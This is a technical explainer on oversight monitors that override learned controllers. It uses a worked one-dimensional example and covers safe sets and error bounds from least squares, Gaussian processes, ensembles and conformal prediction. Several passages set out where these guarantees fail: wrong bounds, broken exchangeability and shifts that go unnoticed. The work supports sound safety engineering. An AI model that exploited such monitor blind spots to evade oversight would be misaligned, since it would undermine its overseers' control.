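# Oversight monitors built from approximate models of learning systems: robustness and operating-region guarantees

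## The monitored system, its model and the region it must stay in

An oversight monitor is a program that watches another system while it runs and overrides it when its next action could lead to failure. Engineers use such monitors for systems that have learned their behaviour from data, because nobody can check in advance everything a learned system will do, while the monitor can be simple enough to verify. To tell a harmless action from a harmful one, the monitor needs a model of what each action leads to, and that model is always approximate. Control engineers have studied how much a monitor can guarantee when its model is somewhat wrong for about half a century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

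### The feedback loop, with numbers

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, with the next input, determine what it does next. For an aircraft, these are roughly its position, speed and attitude. The input is whatever can be set from outside, such as the rudder and the throttle. A controller is a rule for choosing the input based on the state. The input changes the state, and the controller uses the new state to choose the next input. This cycle is called the feedback loop. The monitored system, which control engineers call the plant, is the system under oversight together with the part of the world it acts on.

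Oversight adds a monitor and a backup, or fallback, controller to the loop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how they work with a primary controller, which is built for performance. The primary controller proposes an input, the monitor checks it, and the backup controller's input replaces it when necessary. The paper opens with the case of an F-16 fighter whose student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller in this case was a human, but it could have been a neural network, since the monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works.

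A system with a single number for its state is enough to show all of this at work. Let x be the deviation from the operating point, the state at which the designers want the system to run. One may picture a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. The nominal model, the approximate description from which the engineer builds the controller and the monitor, is

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| at most 0.3.

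The true system adds a model error e(t) that nobody knows exactly:

x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t) + e(t), with |e(t)| at most 0.2|x(t)| + 0.03.

| Number | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | without correction, a deviation grows by a tenth at every step |
| 0.3 | the largest correction available in one step |
| 0.2 | the part of the possible model error that grows with the deviation |
| 0.03 | the possible error that remains even at the operating point |
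| 2 | the deviation beyond which the system has failed |

Suppose x is 0.5 and the learned controller proposes u = 0.3, a push in the wrong direction. The model predicts 0.55 + 0.3 = 0.85. The error bound at x = 0.5 is 0.13, so the true next state lies between 0.72 and 0.98. If it is 0.90, the residual (observed minus predicted state) is 0.05, which is within the bound. If the fallback controller had acted instead, with u = −0.3, the model would have predicted 0.25, and the worst possible outcome would have been 0.38. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a monitor of this type, which predicts the state one step ahead, passes the proposed input if that state is safe, and otherwise sends the backup input. Whether 0.98 is safe depends on what a controller can still do from there.

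Engineers did not normally give model error its own term, with a limit on its size, until the late 1970s. The favoured theory of the preceding years, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (LQG), computes the best controller for a linear model with random noise and assumes that the model is correct. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, describe disappointing results on realistic problems. In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine brought the vessel unexpectedly to the surface in simulations of moderately rough seas, and a study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also disappointed. In 1978 John Doyle showed by a simple counterexample that LQG designs can have almost no tolerance for model error. The military specifications quoted by Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*,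 also left a gap in testing, because they varied one feedback path at a time and held the others at their nominal values, although a change of altitude or speed alters the effect of every control surface at once. Doyle (1996), in *Robust and optimal control*, wrote that LQG had had relatively little impact on practical design, and that one motive for the H-infinity methods that followed was to emphasise uncertainty about the plant.

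### What "learning system" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different objects, and monitors for different objects may need models of quite different things.

Often the learning system is a trained controller acting on a physical or digital world, such as a robot arm, an aircraft, or a set of databases that a software agent reaches through its calls. The model then describes the dynamics of that world, and the network only supplies inputs. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a main attraction of the approach, because engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time the primary controller changes. In the running example, the factor 1.1 describes the vehicle and would stay the same if a different network did the steering.

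Some of the dynamics of interest in a generative model, such as a language model, are inside the network. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) treats the activations passed between layers, or the text produced so far, as a state that advances step by step. Once the model interacts with people or uses tools, its outputs also affect its later inputs through an outside world that the paper describes as unknown, partially observed and beyond the model's control. An accurate model of the network would therefore still cover only part of the monitored system.

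When a system's parameters are still changing, the state can be the parameters. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) writes training as w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t), where w is the vector of the network's weights, u is the update that the training algorithm applies, and ξ is the noise from estimating each update on a small random batch of data. The paper represents the trained model's behaviour by a separate quantity, y, which is a weighted sum of the entries of w, plus noise. This relation is highly simplified, and a guarantee about the weights extends to behaviour only as far as some such relation holds.

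A system can also learn while it acts. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) had a small quadrotor drone learn vertical flight by trial and error close to the ground. Their safety analysis used a simple point-mass model of the drone and no model of the learning algorithm. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) likewise starts from a safety filter around a policy that is still learning. The filter consists of a monitor that computes a safety margin, a fallback policy and a rule for when to intervene. In such designs, a change in the policy's weights does not invalidate the monitor's model, because that model does not describe the weights. If a monitor instead relies on a model of the network's activations, retraining the network may invalidate the entire fitted model.

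### Constraint set, safe set and operating region

The constraint set contains the states that do not count as failure. In the running example, it is every x with |x| at most 2. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman and a lead aircraft that must never come within 30 metres of each other.

A state can satisfy the constraint now even though a violation is already inevitable. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall yet, but it will. In a simple model of a car and a wall, with the braking force scaled to one unit, a car at distance D can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2D). This limit is 2 at distance 2, and 1 at distance 0.5. A car above the limit is still inside the constraint set, but braking can no longer prevent a collision.

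The safe set excludes such states. It is the largest subset of the constraint set in which some controller can keep the system, whatever the error, as long as it is within the error bound. Fisac and colleagues define it this way and call it the maximal robust controlled invariant set, where "invariant" means that a system which starts inside stays inside. Hobbs and colleagues use "safe set" more broadly, for any invariant subset of the constraint set, and reserve "viability kernel" for the largest one in which a controller can keep the system.

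In the running example, if the state starts at x = 1.5, the controller applies the full correction of 0.3 at every step, and the error is as bad as the bound allows, the state goes to 1.68, 1.91 and then 2.22, so the system fails at the third step. From x = 0.5, the same policy brings the state to 0.38 at worst and can then lower it further. The boundary between these two cases is |x| = 0.9, where full correction and the worst error leave the deviation unchanged. No controller can rule out failure from x = 1.5, but failure isn't certain, because with no error the state would fall to 1.35 and then to about 1.19.

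Model error and limited input together shrink the set that a controller can hold to less than half the width of the constraint set. Without the error term, the whole constraint set would be safe, since the nominal model implies that even x = 2 is recoverable (2.2 − 0.3 = 1.9). The input limit matters just as much, because a controller with unlimited input could cancel the 1.1x term, leaving only an error of at most 0.43 from x = 2.

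This also determines whether the monitor should override the proposal of u = 0.3 at x = 0.5. The predicted state, 0.85, lies inside the safe set, but the worst case, 0.98, does not, so a monitor built for the worst case has to override. The designers choose the operating region, which is the set of states around the operating point in which they want the system to stay, but they cannot promise to keep the system within a region that extends beyond the safe set.

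Safety in this sense requires only that the system never leave the permitted states, whereas stability requires it to stay near the operating point and return there after a disturbance. Hobbs and colleagues call stability the stronger condition, since any region that is stable under a controller is also invariant under it. An engineer can therefore prove safety by proving stability, provided the stable region fits inside the constraint set. Safety does not imply stability, because a controller that lets x wander between −0.9 and 0.9 forever is safe even though x never settles. In the running example, no controller can guarantee that x settles exactly at zero, because an error of up to 0.03 can push it away again.

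Machine-learning researchers sometimes use "stability" to mean that a model still performs well when the data shift. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point to such work in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*. A fixed mapping from inputs to outputs can have this property without any state that changes over time, so evidence for it does not bear on whether a feedback loop will stay near its operating point.

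Both the model and the guarantee are local. The model in the running example describes the system well near zero and poorly far from it, with a possible error of 0.03 at the operating point, 0.13 at a deviation of 0.5 and 0.43 at the edge of failure. Lehtomaki and colleagues observed that a model is usually reasonable only for inputs limited in size and rate of change, and that its makers rarely state those limits because no rule requires them to. Fisac and colleagues call a model locally reliable at a state if the true error there is strictly inside the bound. If neither the error nor the bound can change abruptly from one state to the next, the model stays reliable for at least as long as the margin between them divided by the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink. A local guarantee holds for a stated set of starting states. If a shock pushes the system outside that set, the guarantee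 no longer applies.

### Three kinds of guarantee

A worst-case guarantee covers every error within the bound, for all time. Fisac and colleagues prove one with a condition attached: if the bound is correct everywhere, the learned controller may do as it likes inside the safe set, the safe action takes over at the edge, and the system never leaves. (Their drone moves continuously. The running example moves in jumps, so its monitor has to act a step earlier.)

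Such a guarantee does not cover cases where the bound is wrong. At x = 0.9, where the bound is 0.21, a single error of 0.25 carries the state to 0.94 despite full correction. From there, even errors within the bound can cause failure in thirteen steps. Similarly, in the drone experiments, when the experimenters turned on a fan, whose disturbance the drone had not encountered before, the drone could hit the ground even under a policy designed for the worst case, unless a further check detected that the model no longer fitted. A wider bound makes such failures less likely, but it also shrinks the safe set and makes the monitor interfere more.

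Some errors have no firm limit. Gaussian noise can in principle take any value, so it may be impossible to guarantee that a system will stay within its permitted states for all time. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example in which the next state is the input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the permitted states are those between −1 and 1. Even with the best input, zero, the chance of failure is at least 30 per cent at every step, so the chance of lasting ten steps is below 3 per cent. The paper therefore bounds the K-step exit probability, which is the probability that the system leaves the permitted set at some point within K steps of a given start. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) takes the same finite-horizon approach for Gaussian disturbances.

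A probability over runs does not guarantee that any single run will stay in the region, and it does not cover anything after step K. It also depends on assumptions about the noise, although these can be fairly loose. The main result of Cosner and colleagues needs only limits on the variance and on how far one step can fall short of expectation, and it still holds if the noise changes within those limits. The size of the probability also matters. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation sets the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure at a probability of one in a billion.

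The two kinds can combine, so readers need to check what the percentage refers to. Fisac and colleagues estimate their error bound from data at a chosen confidence level, then protect against every error within it. The confidence level applies to the bound itself, so if the bound is wrong, it may be wrong on every run rather than posing a small independent risk each time.

A guarantee that controls only the false-alarm rate is much weaker, and it is common in recent work on robots. A false alarm is one raised while the monitored condition still holds, which for these robots means during a run that succeeds. The monitor gives each moment of a run a failure score and sounds an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. One version, described in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), sets the threshold using the highest score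 from each of a number of successful runs. If a new successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to fall at any rank among theirs. With 19 recorded successes and the threshold at the largest of their scores, the chance of a false alarm on the next success is therefore at most one in twenty.

"Of the same kind" means exchangeable, meaning that the old and new runs could be swapped without changing the statistics. This condition may fail on new tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which tests failure detectors on tasks absent from both training and calibration, warns that false-alarm rates on such tasks may depart from the chosen level. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that scores on successful runs looked much alike on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. This similarity is encouraging for those robots and tasks, but it is an observation about them that the guarantee does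 not cover.

Even where exchangeability holds, the bound does not guarantee that a monitor will detect failures, since a monitor that never sounds an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, develops monitors that need no examples of failure. This helps when failures are rare or expensive, but successes alone cannot establish how many failures a threshold will catch. *Calibrated Latent Probing* also sets out a stricter test, in which a threshold must both limit false alarms and achieve a minimum rate of alarms at or before the moment of failure. This test requires recorded failures. The minimum alarm rate is usually more important for safety because, as *SAFE* notes, a missed failure can do far more damage than a false alarm.

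## Fitting a model and bounding its error

### Does a monitor need a model?

A monitor that judges an action before it happens needs some way to predict the result, whereas a robot failure detector that compares a score with a threshold needs no description of how the robot moves. Even a simple rule like "override when |x| exceeds 0.9" depends on a model, because 0.9 is calculated from the growth factor, the correction limit and the error bound. An engineer without a model could look for the threshold by trial and error, but this would cause some failures.

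Some theorems make the stronger claim that anything controlling a system well must contain a model of it. The best-known version is the cybernetics slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem behind this slogan proves much less. It shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must follow a deterministic rule. Proponents call that rule a model, even though it could prescribe the same action in every state.

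The internal model principle of control theory has more content. Informally, it holds that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*). Suppose the model error in the running example is a constant push of 0.03, and the controller applies u = −0.6x. The deviation x then settles at 0.06, where x = 0.5x + 0.03. If the controller also keeps a running total z of past deviations and applies u = −0.6x − 0.1z, the system settles with x at exactly zero and z at 0.3. The controller then keeps applying −0.03 even though the deviation is zero. The running total, which engineers call an integrator, has become a copy of the constant source of the push.

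Wonham's proof needs four assumptions. From every initial state, the whole system must settle into a regime driven by the outside world. Regulation in that regime must be perfect. The controller must respond to the outside world only through the tracking error, and run on its own while that error is zero. Finally, observing the controller's states over time must be enough to distinguish the outside source's states from one another. The resulting model describes the source of the push and does not include the factor 1.1.

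Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, observe that a controller cannot run on its own when there is noise and the target includes a margin, because it must keep reacting to stay inside the target. The same applies to a monitor that holds x between −0.9 and 0.9 against an unknown error, so the principle does not show that the monitor needs an internal model.

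The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns agents that pursue many different goals. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent sees the state in full. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's chance of success on every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, then its choices determine each transition probability P to within

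√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent must take action a in state s many times, and its first move commits it to betting that the result s′ will follow either at most k times or more than k times. As k rises, a competent agent switches from the second bet to the first near the number of times s′ should occur, which reveals the probability that a in s leads to s′. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered model was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

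For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the formula gives an error of at most 0.1. For a rare transition with P = 0.01, the bound is about 0.02, so a model that assigned the transition zero probability would satisfy it. Rare transitions are often the ones that matter for safety. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, and they stress that the theorem does not show whether an agent uses its model to plan.

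*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to stochastic agents and partially observed worlds. The extension requires δ below one half and goals that refer to the true states. An agent may achieve such a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without any knowledge of the underlying world.

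Neither theorem establishes whether a monitor needs a model, since both are about the system that pursues the goals. Richens and colleagues do suggest using theirs in oversight, to extract a model from a capable agent when nobody can build one directly. An agent that plans badly may know more than the procedure recovers, and the monitor's designers would still have to bound the extracted model's error.

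### State, data and model class

The first step is to choose the state variables. They must at least show whether the system has failed, and together with the input they should determine the next state as nearly as possible. For a vehicle in a lane, the deviation alone may be enough at low speed, but at high speed the sideways velocity matters too. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that which parts of the world a model covers, and in how much detail, can depend on what helps an agent predict and decide. If past residuals help to predict the next one, the state probably lacks a variable.

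Every added variable requires more data, and the data must vary enough to separate the variables' effects. Suppose an engineer wants to estimate a and b in x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) from recordings of a vehicle whose controller always applies u = −0.5x. Each recorded step then obeys x(t+1) = (a − 0.5b)x(t), so the data determine only that a − 0.5b is 0.6. The true pair, a = 1.1 and b = 1, and the incorrect pair, a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, both fit perfectly. The incorrect pair predicts that a full correction moves the vehicle by only 0.15, half the true distance. The engineer could detect this error by adding small random variations to the input, but not by collecting more data from the same controller.

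Control engineers call data persistently exciting when they vary enough in every direction to identify all the coefficients. Safety limits the experiments an engineer can run to collect such data. Beyond |x| = 0.9 no controller can guarantee recovery, so an experiment there may end in failure. Data therefore tend to be scarcest for the states where the monitor most needs them.

The model can range from two coefficients to a large neural network. A linear model needs little data and has explicit error formulas, but it cannot represent a curve. More flexible models can, but they need more data and have weaker guarantees. Engineers often combine the two by keeping a simple nominal model and fitting a second function to its residuals.

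A low average error on held-out data is not enough to trust any of these models, because a planner does not pick actions at random. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2026) describes model exploitation, in which an optimiser finds trajectories that do well under the model but fail in reality. If a planner compares a thousand candidate actions by their predicted results, the model is probably too optimistic about the winner. A monitor therefore needs an error bound that holds at the states and inputs a planner might choose.

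### Finite-sample bounds for linear models

The oldest way to fit a linear model is least squares, which chooses the a and b that minimise the sum of [x(t+1) − ax(t) − bu(t)]² over the recorded steps. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, review how many steps this takes. Ignoring a term that grows slowly with T, the coefficients are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of steps T satisfies

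T ≥ c · v / (ε²λ) · d · log(d/δ).

Here v is the variance of the noise, λ measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, d is the total number of state variables and inputs, and c is a constant. The formula applies only when the run is longer than a minimum length. Up to logarithmic factors, the error falls as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as much data.

In the running example, suppose the engineer knows that b = 1 and records the vehicle under u = −0.5x, so that only the combined factor 0.6 is uncertain. For a single factor a between −1 and 1, a classical result of Mann and Wald, which Tsiamis and colleagues quote, gives the estimate a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/T), where T is the number of steps. With a = 0.6 and T = 64, the standard error is 0.1, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.2 either side of the estimate. That would account for the 0.2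 in the error bound. The engineer believes the growth factor is 1.1 but cannot rule out anything between 0.9 and 1.3. With 256 steps, the 0.2 in the bound would fall to 0.1, and the safe set would widen from 0.9 to 1.35.

Mann and Wald's formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data. The finite-sample bounds hold for a stated number of steps, but Tsiamis and colleagues warn that their constants are typically much larger than the limiting formula implies. A third option is a confidence region computed from the recorded data, which is narrow for the coefficients that the data determine well and wide for the others. Computing it requires the noise variance, or an upper limit on it, but not the true coefficients.

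Tsiamis and colleagues derive their version for a linear system with a fully measured state, independent Gaussian noise, inputs that excite the system, and deviations that do not grow when left uncorrected. The factor of 1.1 violates the last assumption. The engineer can instead replace the one long run with many short ones, which requires weaker conditions on stability, or use a simple controller to hold the vehicle steady during the recording, as above.

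Linearity is the assumption most likely to cause trouble. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the vehicle under u = −0.5x almost never strays more than 0.05 from the operating point. The engineer can then use a bound on the coefficients to draw conclusions about x = 0.9 only by assuming that the same linear relationship holds eighteen times further out than the data.

### Gaussian-process bands

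A Gaussian process avoids the straight line. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that expresses how strongly the values of the unknown function at x and x′ should resemble each other. From the data it computes a best estimate μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which is small near recorded points and large far away. If f is the true function, the useful guarantee has the form

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x ) ≥ 1 − δ.

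The error bound must hold for all x because a planner will search through many states. *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees* (2021) explains that the Gaussian process alone does not supply this guarantee. The process's spread describes a degree of belief about a random function, whereas robust control needs a set that contains one fixed, true function. An upper limit B on the norm of f links the two. The norm measures how large and how wiggly f is relative to the kernel.

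An example with one data point shows how the error bound depends on B, the assumed bound on the norm of f. Let f be the model error as a function of the state, let the kernel be exp(−(x − x′)²), and suppose a noise-free measurement shows no error at x = 0. The estimate is then zero everywhere, σ(x) is √(1 − exp(−2x²)), and the error can be at most Bσ(x). With B = 0.5, this bound is 0.07 at x = 0.1, 0.31 at x = 0.5 and 0.50 at x = 2. If the true norm is 1, the bounds should be twice as large, but the single measurement is not enough to detect this.

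Noisy data add a second term to the error bound. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound with one term equal to B times a spread that reflects missing data, and another for the noise. It derives the noise term for bounded noise, noise with tails like a Gaussian's, noise with somewhat heavier tails, and noise for which only the variance is known. Weaker assumptions give a wider band, which can become too wide to use when only the variance is known. In a simulated control task with a safety constraint, the paper's band let the controller find a provably safe input in more states than a standard older band did, because it had less unnecessary width.

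In practice, many engineers set β to 2 instead of deriving it from theory. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examine a popular family of algorithms that tune a controller while trying only settings they have classed as safe. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation used such a rule of thumb, which voids the safety guarantee, and in their simulations the true function left the band even in fairly easy cases. The correct β still depends on B, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive B from ordinary engineering knowledge. When they supplied a B that was too small, significant safety violations followed.

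Recent work has not removed the difficulty of choosing B. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) uses data to estimate a B that exceeds the true function's norm with high probability, but it assumes that this norm and the norms of randomly generated functions come from the same distribution. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) offers another estimate and describes the difficulty as a severe obstacle to using such bounds in practice. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) reduces the computation for large data sets but still takes B as given.

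The Bayesian approach instead treats f as a random draw from the Gaussian process, so it doesn't need B. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) discusses both approaches and recommends the non-Bayesian one when a controller needs robust safety guarantees.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to assume limits on the noise and on how fast f can change (a Lipschitz constant), which engineers can check against physics. The running example's bound has this form. If the systematic error is zero at x = 0 and changes by at most 0.2 per unit of x, and the noise never exceeds 0.03, the total error is at most 0.2|x| + 0.03. Each measurement can then narrow the range of possible systematic error. A residual of 0.05 at x = 0.5 puts the systematic error there between 0.02 and 0.08, and so between 0 and 0.10 at x = 0.6. Without that measurement, the range at x = 0.6 would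 be −0.12 to 0.12.

### Ensembles

Neural networks usually have no kernel or norm to work with, so engineers commonly use an ensemble instead. They train several networks on the same task, with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. The average of the networks' outputs, μ(x), is the prediction, and their standard deviation, s(x), measures uncertainty. The band is μ(x) ± κs(x) for some chosen κ. Ensembles are easy to build, and their members often disagree more in unfamiliar states.

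No theorem turns this disagreement into an error bound without further assumptions. If y is the true value, an identity holds at every state:

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (μ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − μ)².

The last term is the disagreement. The term that matters for the monitor is (μ − y)², the error the members share, which can be large even when the disagreement is zero.

Suppose the true system contains an extra term of 0.05x³, which the error bound allows everywhere inside the constraint set. The term is at most 0.00005 between −0.1 and 0.1, so five linear models fitted to data from that range would miss it. At x = 1.5 their predictions might be close to one another, but all would be off by about 0.17. The predictions of five flexible networks might differ more at that point, but they need not. The band is valid only if the true function lies within κs(x) of the average, and an engineer can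 test that only where there are data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to bound a model's error with a chosen probability, and it works with any model. The engineer fits the model on one part of the data and computes a score, such as the size of the residual, for each point in the rest. With n held-out scores, let q be the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If the held-out scores and the score of a new point are exchangeable, the new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.

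With 99 held-out transitions and α = 0.01, the rank is 99, so q is the largest residual. As with the alarm threshold based on 19 successful runs, only the rank matters, and the next residual has a one in a hundred chance of being the largest of the hundred. This gives 99 per cent coverage for one step for any noise distribution and any model, although a poor model produces a large q.

The 99 per cent coverage is an average over possible sets of held-out data. If transitions are independent, about one such set in twenty would give a q that covers less than 97 per cent of transitions. The coverage is also an average over states. If fewer than one transition in a hundred starts beyond |x| = 0.8, the model's error could exceed q on all of those transitions and the guarantee would still hold. A better score, such as the residual divided by 0.2|x| + 0.03, can help by widening the band away from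 the operating point, but the guarantee is still an average.

The guarantee weakens quickly over many steps. The union bound adds up the chance of a miss at each step, so at 1 per cent per step it reaches 100 per cent after 100 steps and guarantees nothing. If the misses were independent, the chance of having none in 100 steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, but the method does not ensure independence. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of no misses over 100 steps using the union bound, the engineer would need a miss rate of one in ten thousand per step, and at least 9,999 held-out transitions.

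The remedy is to score whole trajectories. The engineer records the largest residual in each of 99 separate runs of 100 steps, and takes the largest of these 99 numbers as q. On the next run, all 100 residuals stay within q with probability at least 99 per cent. This uses about as many recorded steps as the union bound would, but only the runs have to be exchangeable, so steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) scores each trajectory this way, by its largest prediction error. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound the naive route, and learns weights for the errors within a trajectory to make the resulting region as small as possible.

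Two extensions matter for physical systems. A sensor takes readings at intervals, and a vehicle could leave its region between them. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) covers the gaps by using a known limit on how fast the state changes. It extends each region forward and backward in time and keeps the overlap. An engineer may also have one long recording instead of 99 runs. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) derives regions from a single series. Instead of exchangeability, it assumes that the series is stationary (its statistics do not change over time) and meets further regularity conditions.

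A monitor can itself break exchangeability. If the engineer collects the 99 runs without overrides and then switches the monitor on, the vehicle will visit different states and receive different inputs. *Who Moved My Distribution?* covers a related case where the people or vehicles around a robot react to its plans. It collects new calibration trajectories at each iteration because each new plan changes the behaviour the robot has to predict.

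### How one-step error compounds

A monitor that looks several steps ahead has to feed the model its own predictions. Let E(t) be the gap between the true state and the predicted state after t steps. Two things contribute to the gap at the next step. The model makes a fresh error of at most ζ, and it also starts from a slightly wrong state, which it magnifies by a factor of at most L. So E(t+1) ≤ L·E(t) + ζ, and, starting from no gap,

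E(t) ≤ ζ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)) = ζ(L^t − 1)/(L − 1).

*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines this kind of expansion with conformal prediction. In this method, L has to describe only the fitted model, so the engineer can compute it without knowing the true system. The table gives the gap for ζ = 0.05.

| Steps ahead | L = 0.6 | L = 1 (formula becomes ζt) | L = 1.1 |
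|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The last column shows the running example with the planned inputs fixed in advance. After 10 steps the uncertainty nearly fills the safe set, and after 20 it exceeds the distance from the operating point to failure. The first column shows the same vehicle when the prediction includes a controller that applies u = −0.5x at every step. Feedback shrinks old errors faster than new ones arrive, so the gap never exceeds 0.125. The feedback works only while the correction stays within its limit of 0.3, which here means |x| up to 0.6.

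Even the last column is too favourable if the error grows with the deviation. In the running example, the error bound is 0.05 only at |x| = 0.1. If we start at the operating point, apply no correction and use the full bound of 0.2|x| + 0.03, each step multiplies the gap by 1.3 and adds 0.03. The gap reaches 1.28 after 10 steps and exceeds 2 after 12.

When ζ comes from conformal prediction, the formula holds only if every one-step error along the trajectory stays below ζ. If ζ has 99 per cent coverage for a single step, we again need a union bound over the steps, whereas a ζ calibrated on whole trajectories can be used in the formula directly.

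Some planners avoid the recursion by using generative models that produce an entire trajectory at once. Huang and colleagues write that this reduces compounding error, but the states in such a trajectory need not follow from one another under the real dynamics. Their method enforces consistency with a model of those dynamics. If that model is learned, its errors still make the trajectory inconsistent with the real dynamics. It is simpler for a monitor with a reliable sensor to measure the state at each step and predict only one step ahead, though it then needs to know in advance which states the fallback controller can still recover from.

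### What data cannot bound

All these bounds rely on an assumption to extend beyond the data. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) states that estimating how data affect the worst-case model error is impossible in general, and becomes possible only if we assume that the unknown function belongs to a particular class. For states that no run has visited, the bound depends almost entirely on that assumption. A linear model extends its fitted line, and a Gaussian process relies on B. The Lipschitz bound grows at the assumed rate, an assumption that fails if the road has a kerb at x = 1. Conformal prediction gives no separate guarantee for such states, and covers them only to the extent that they are rare in runs like the recorded ones.

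Variables left out of the model are a less obvious problem because their effects can look like harmless noise. Suppose a crosswind pushes the vehicle 0.03 to the left at each step on half of all days and 0.03 to the right on the others. In the pooled data, the residuals average zero and never exceed the bound. If an engineer treats them as independent noise and predicts 10 steps ahead with L = 1.1, they would expect a typical gap of 0.16. But on any given day the pushes all point the same way, so the gap is 0.48, three times as large. A worst-case bound holds whether the pushes are independent or all in one direction. A conformal score computed on whole runs from many different days also covers both cases, but one computed from 99 runs on a single afternoon covers only the wind on that afternoon.

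Conditions can also change after the model is fitted. *When Environments Shift* (2026) trains a generative model to produce calibration scores for given environmental conditions, and uses a robust form of conformal prediction to set the size of its regions. Such methods protect against shifts of the kind and size that the designer has allowed for. Further training of the controller also changes which states the system visits, even if the vehicle stays the same.

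Such a change may be almost undetectable in normal operation. If a heavier load raises the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.35, the extra error is 0.01 at x = 0.05, well within the bound, and it is still within the bound at x = 0.5. At x = 0.9 it is 0.225, which exceeds the bound of 0.21. The model would keep passing checks near the operating point but fail at the edge of the safe set, so checks during operation have to account for which states the data cover as well as the size of the residuals.

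## Designing feedback that tolerates the model's error

The fallback controller has to keep the real system under control, but its designers have only the nominal model and the error bound. In the running example, the simplest candidate is u = −kx, where k is called the gain. It pushes back in proportion to the deviation x.

In the nominal model, the next deviation is (1.1 − k)x, so deviations shrink for any k between 0.1 and 2.1. Below that range, the correction is too weak to stop the growth, and above it, each correction overshoots by more than the original deviation. The model error can add up to 0.2|x| to the size of the next deviation. Every system within the error bound is stable only if |1.1 − k| + 0.2 is less than 1, which means k must be between 0.3 and 1.9. With a gain of 0.2, for example, the deviation shrinks by a tenth at each step in the nominal model but grows by a tenth if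 the true growth factor is 1.3.

| k | Factor per step on the model | Worst factor within the bound | Deviation settles within | Correction reaches 0.3 at \|x\| = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | no limit | 1.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 1.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

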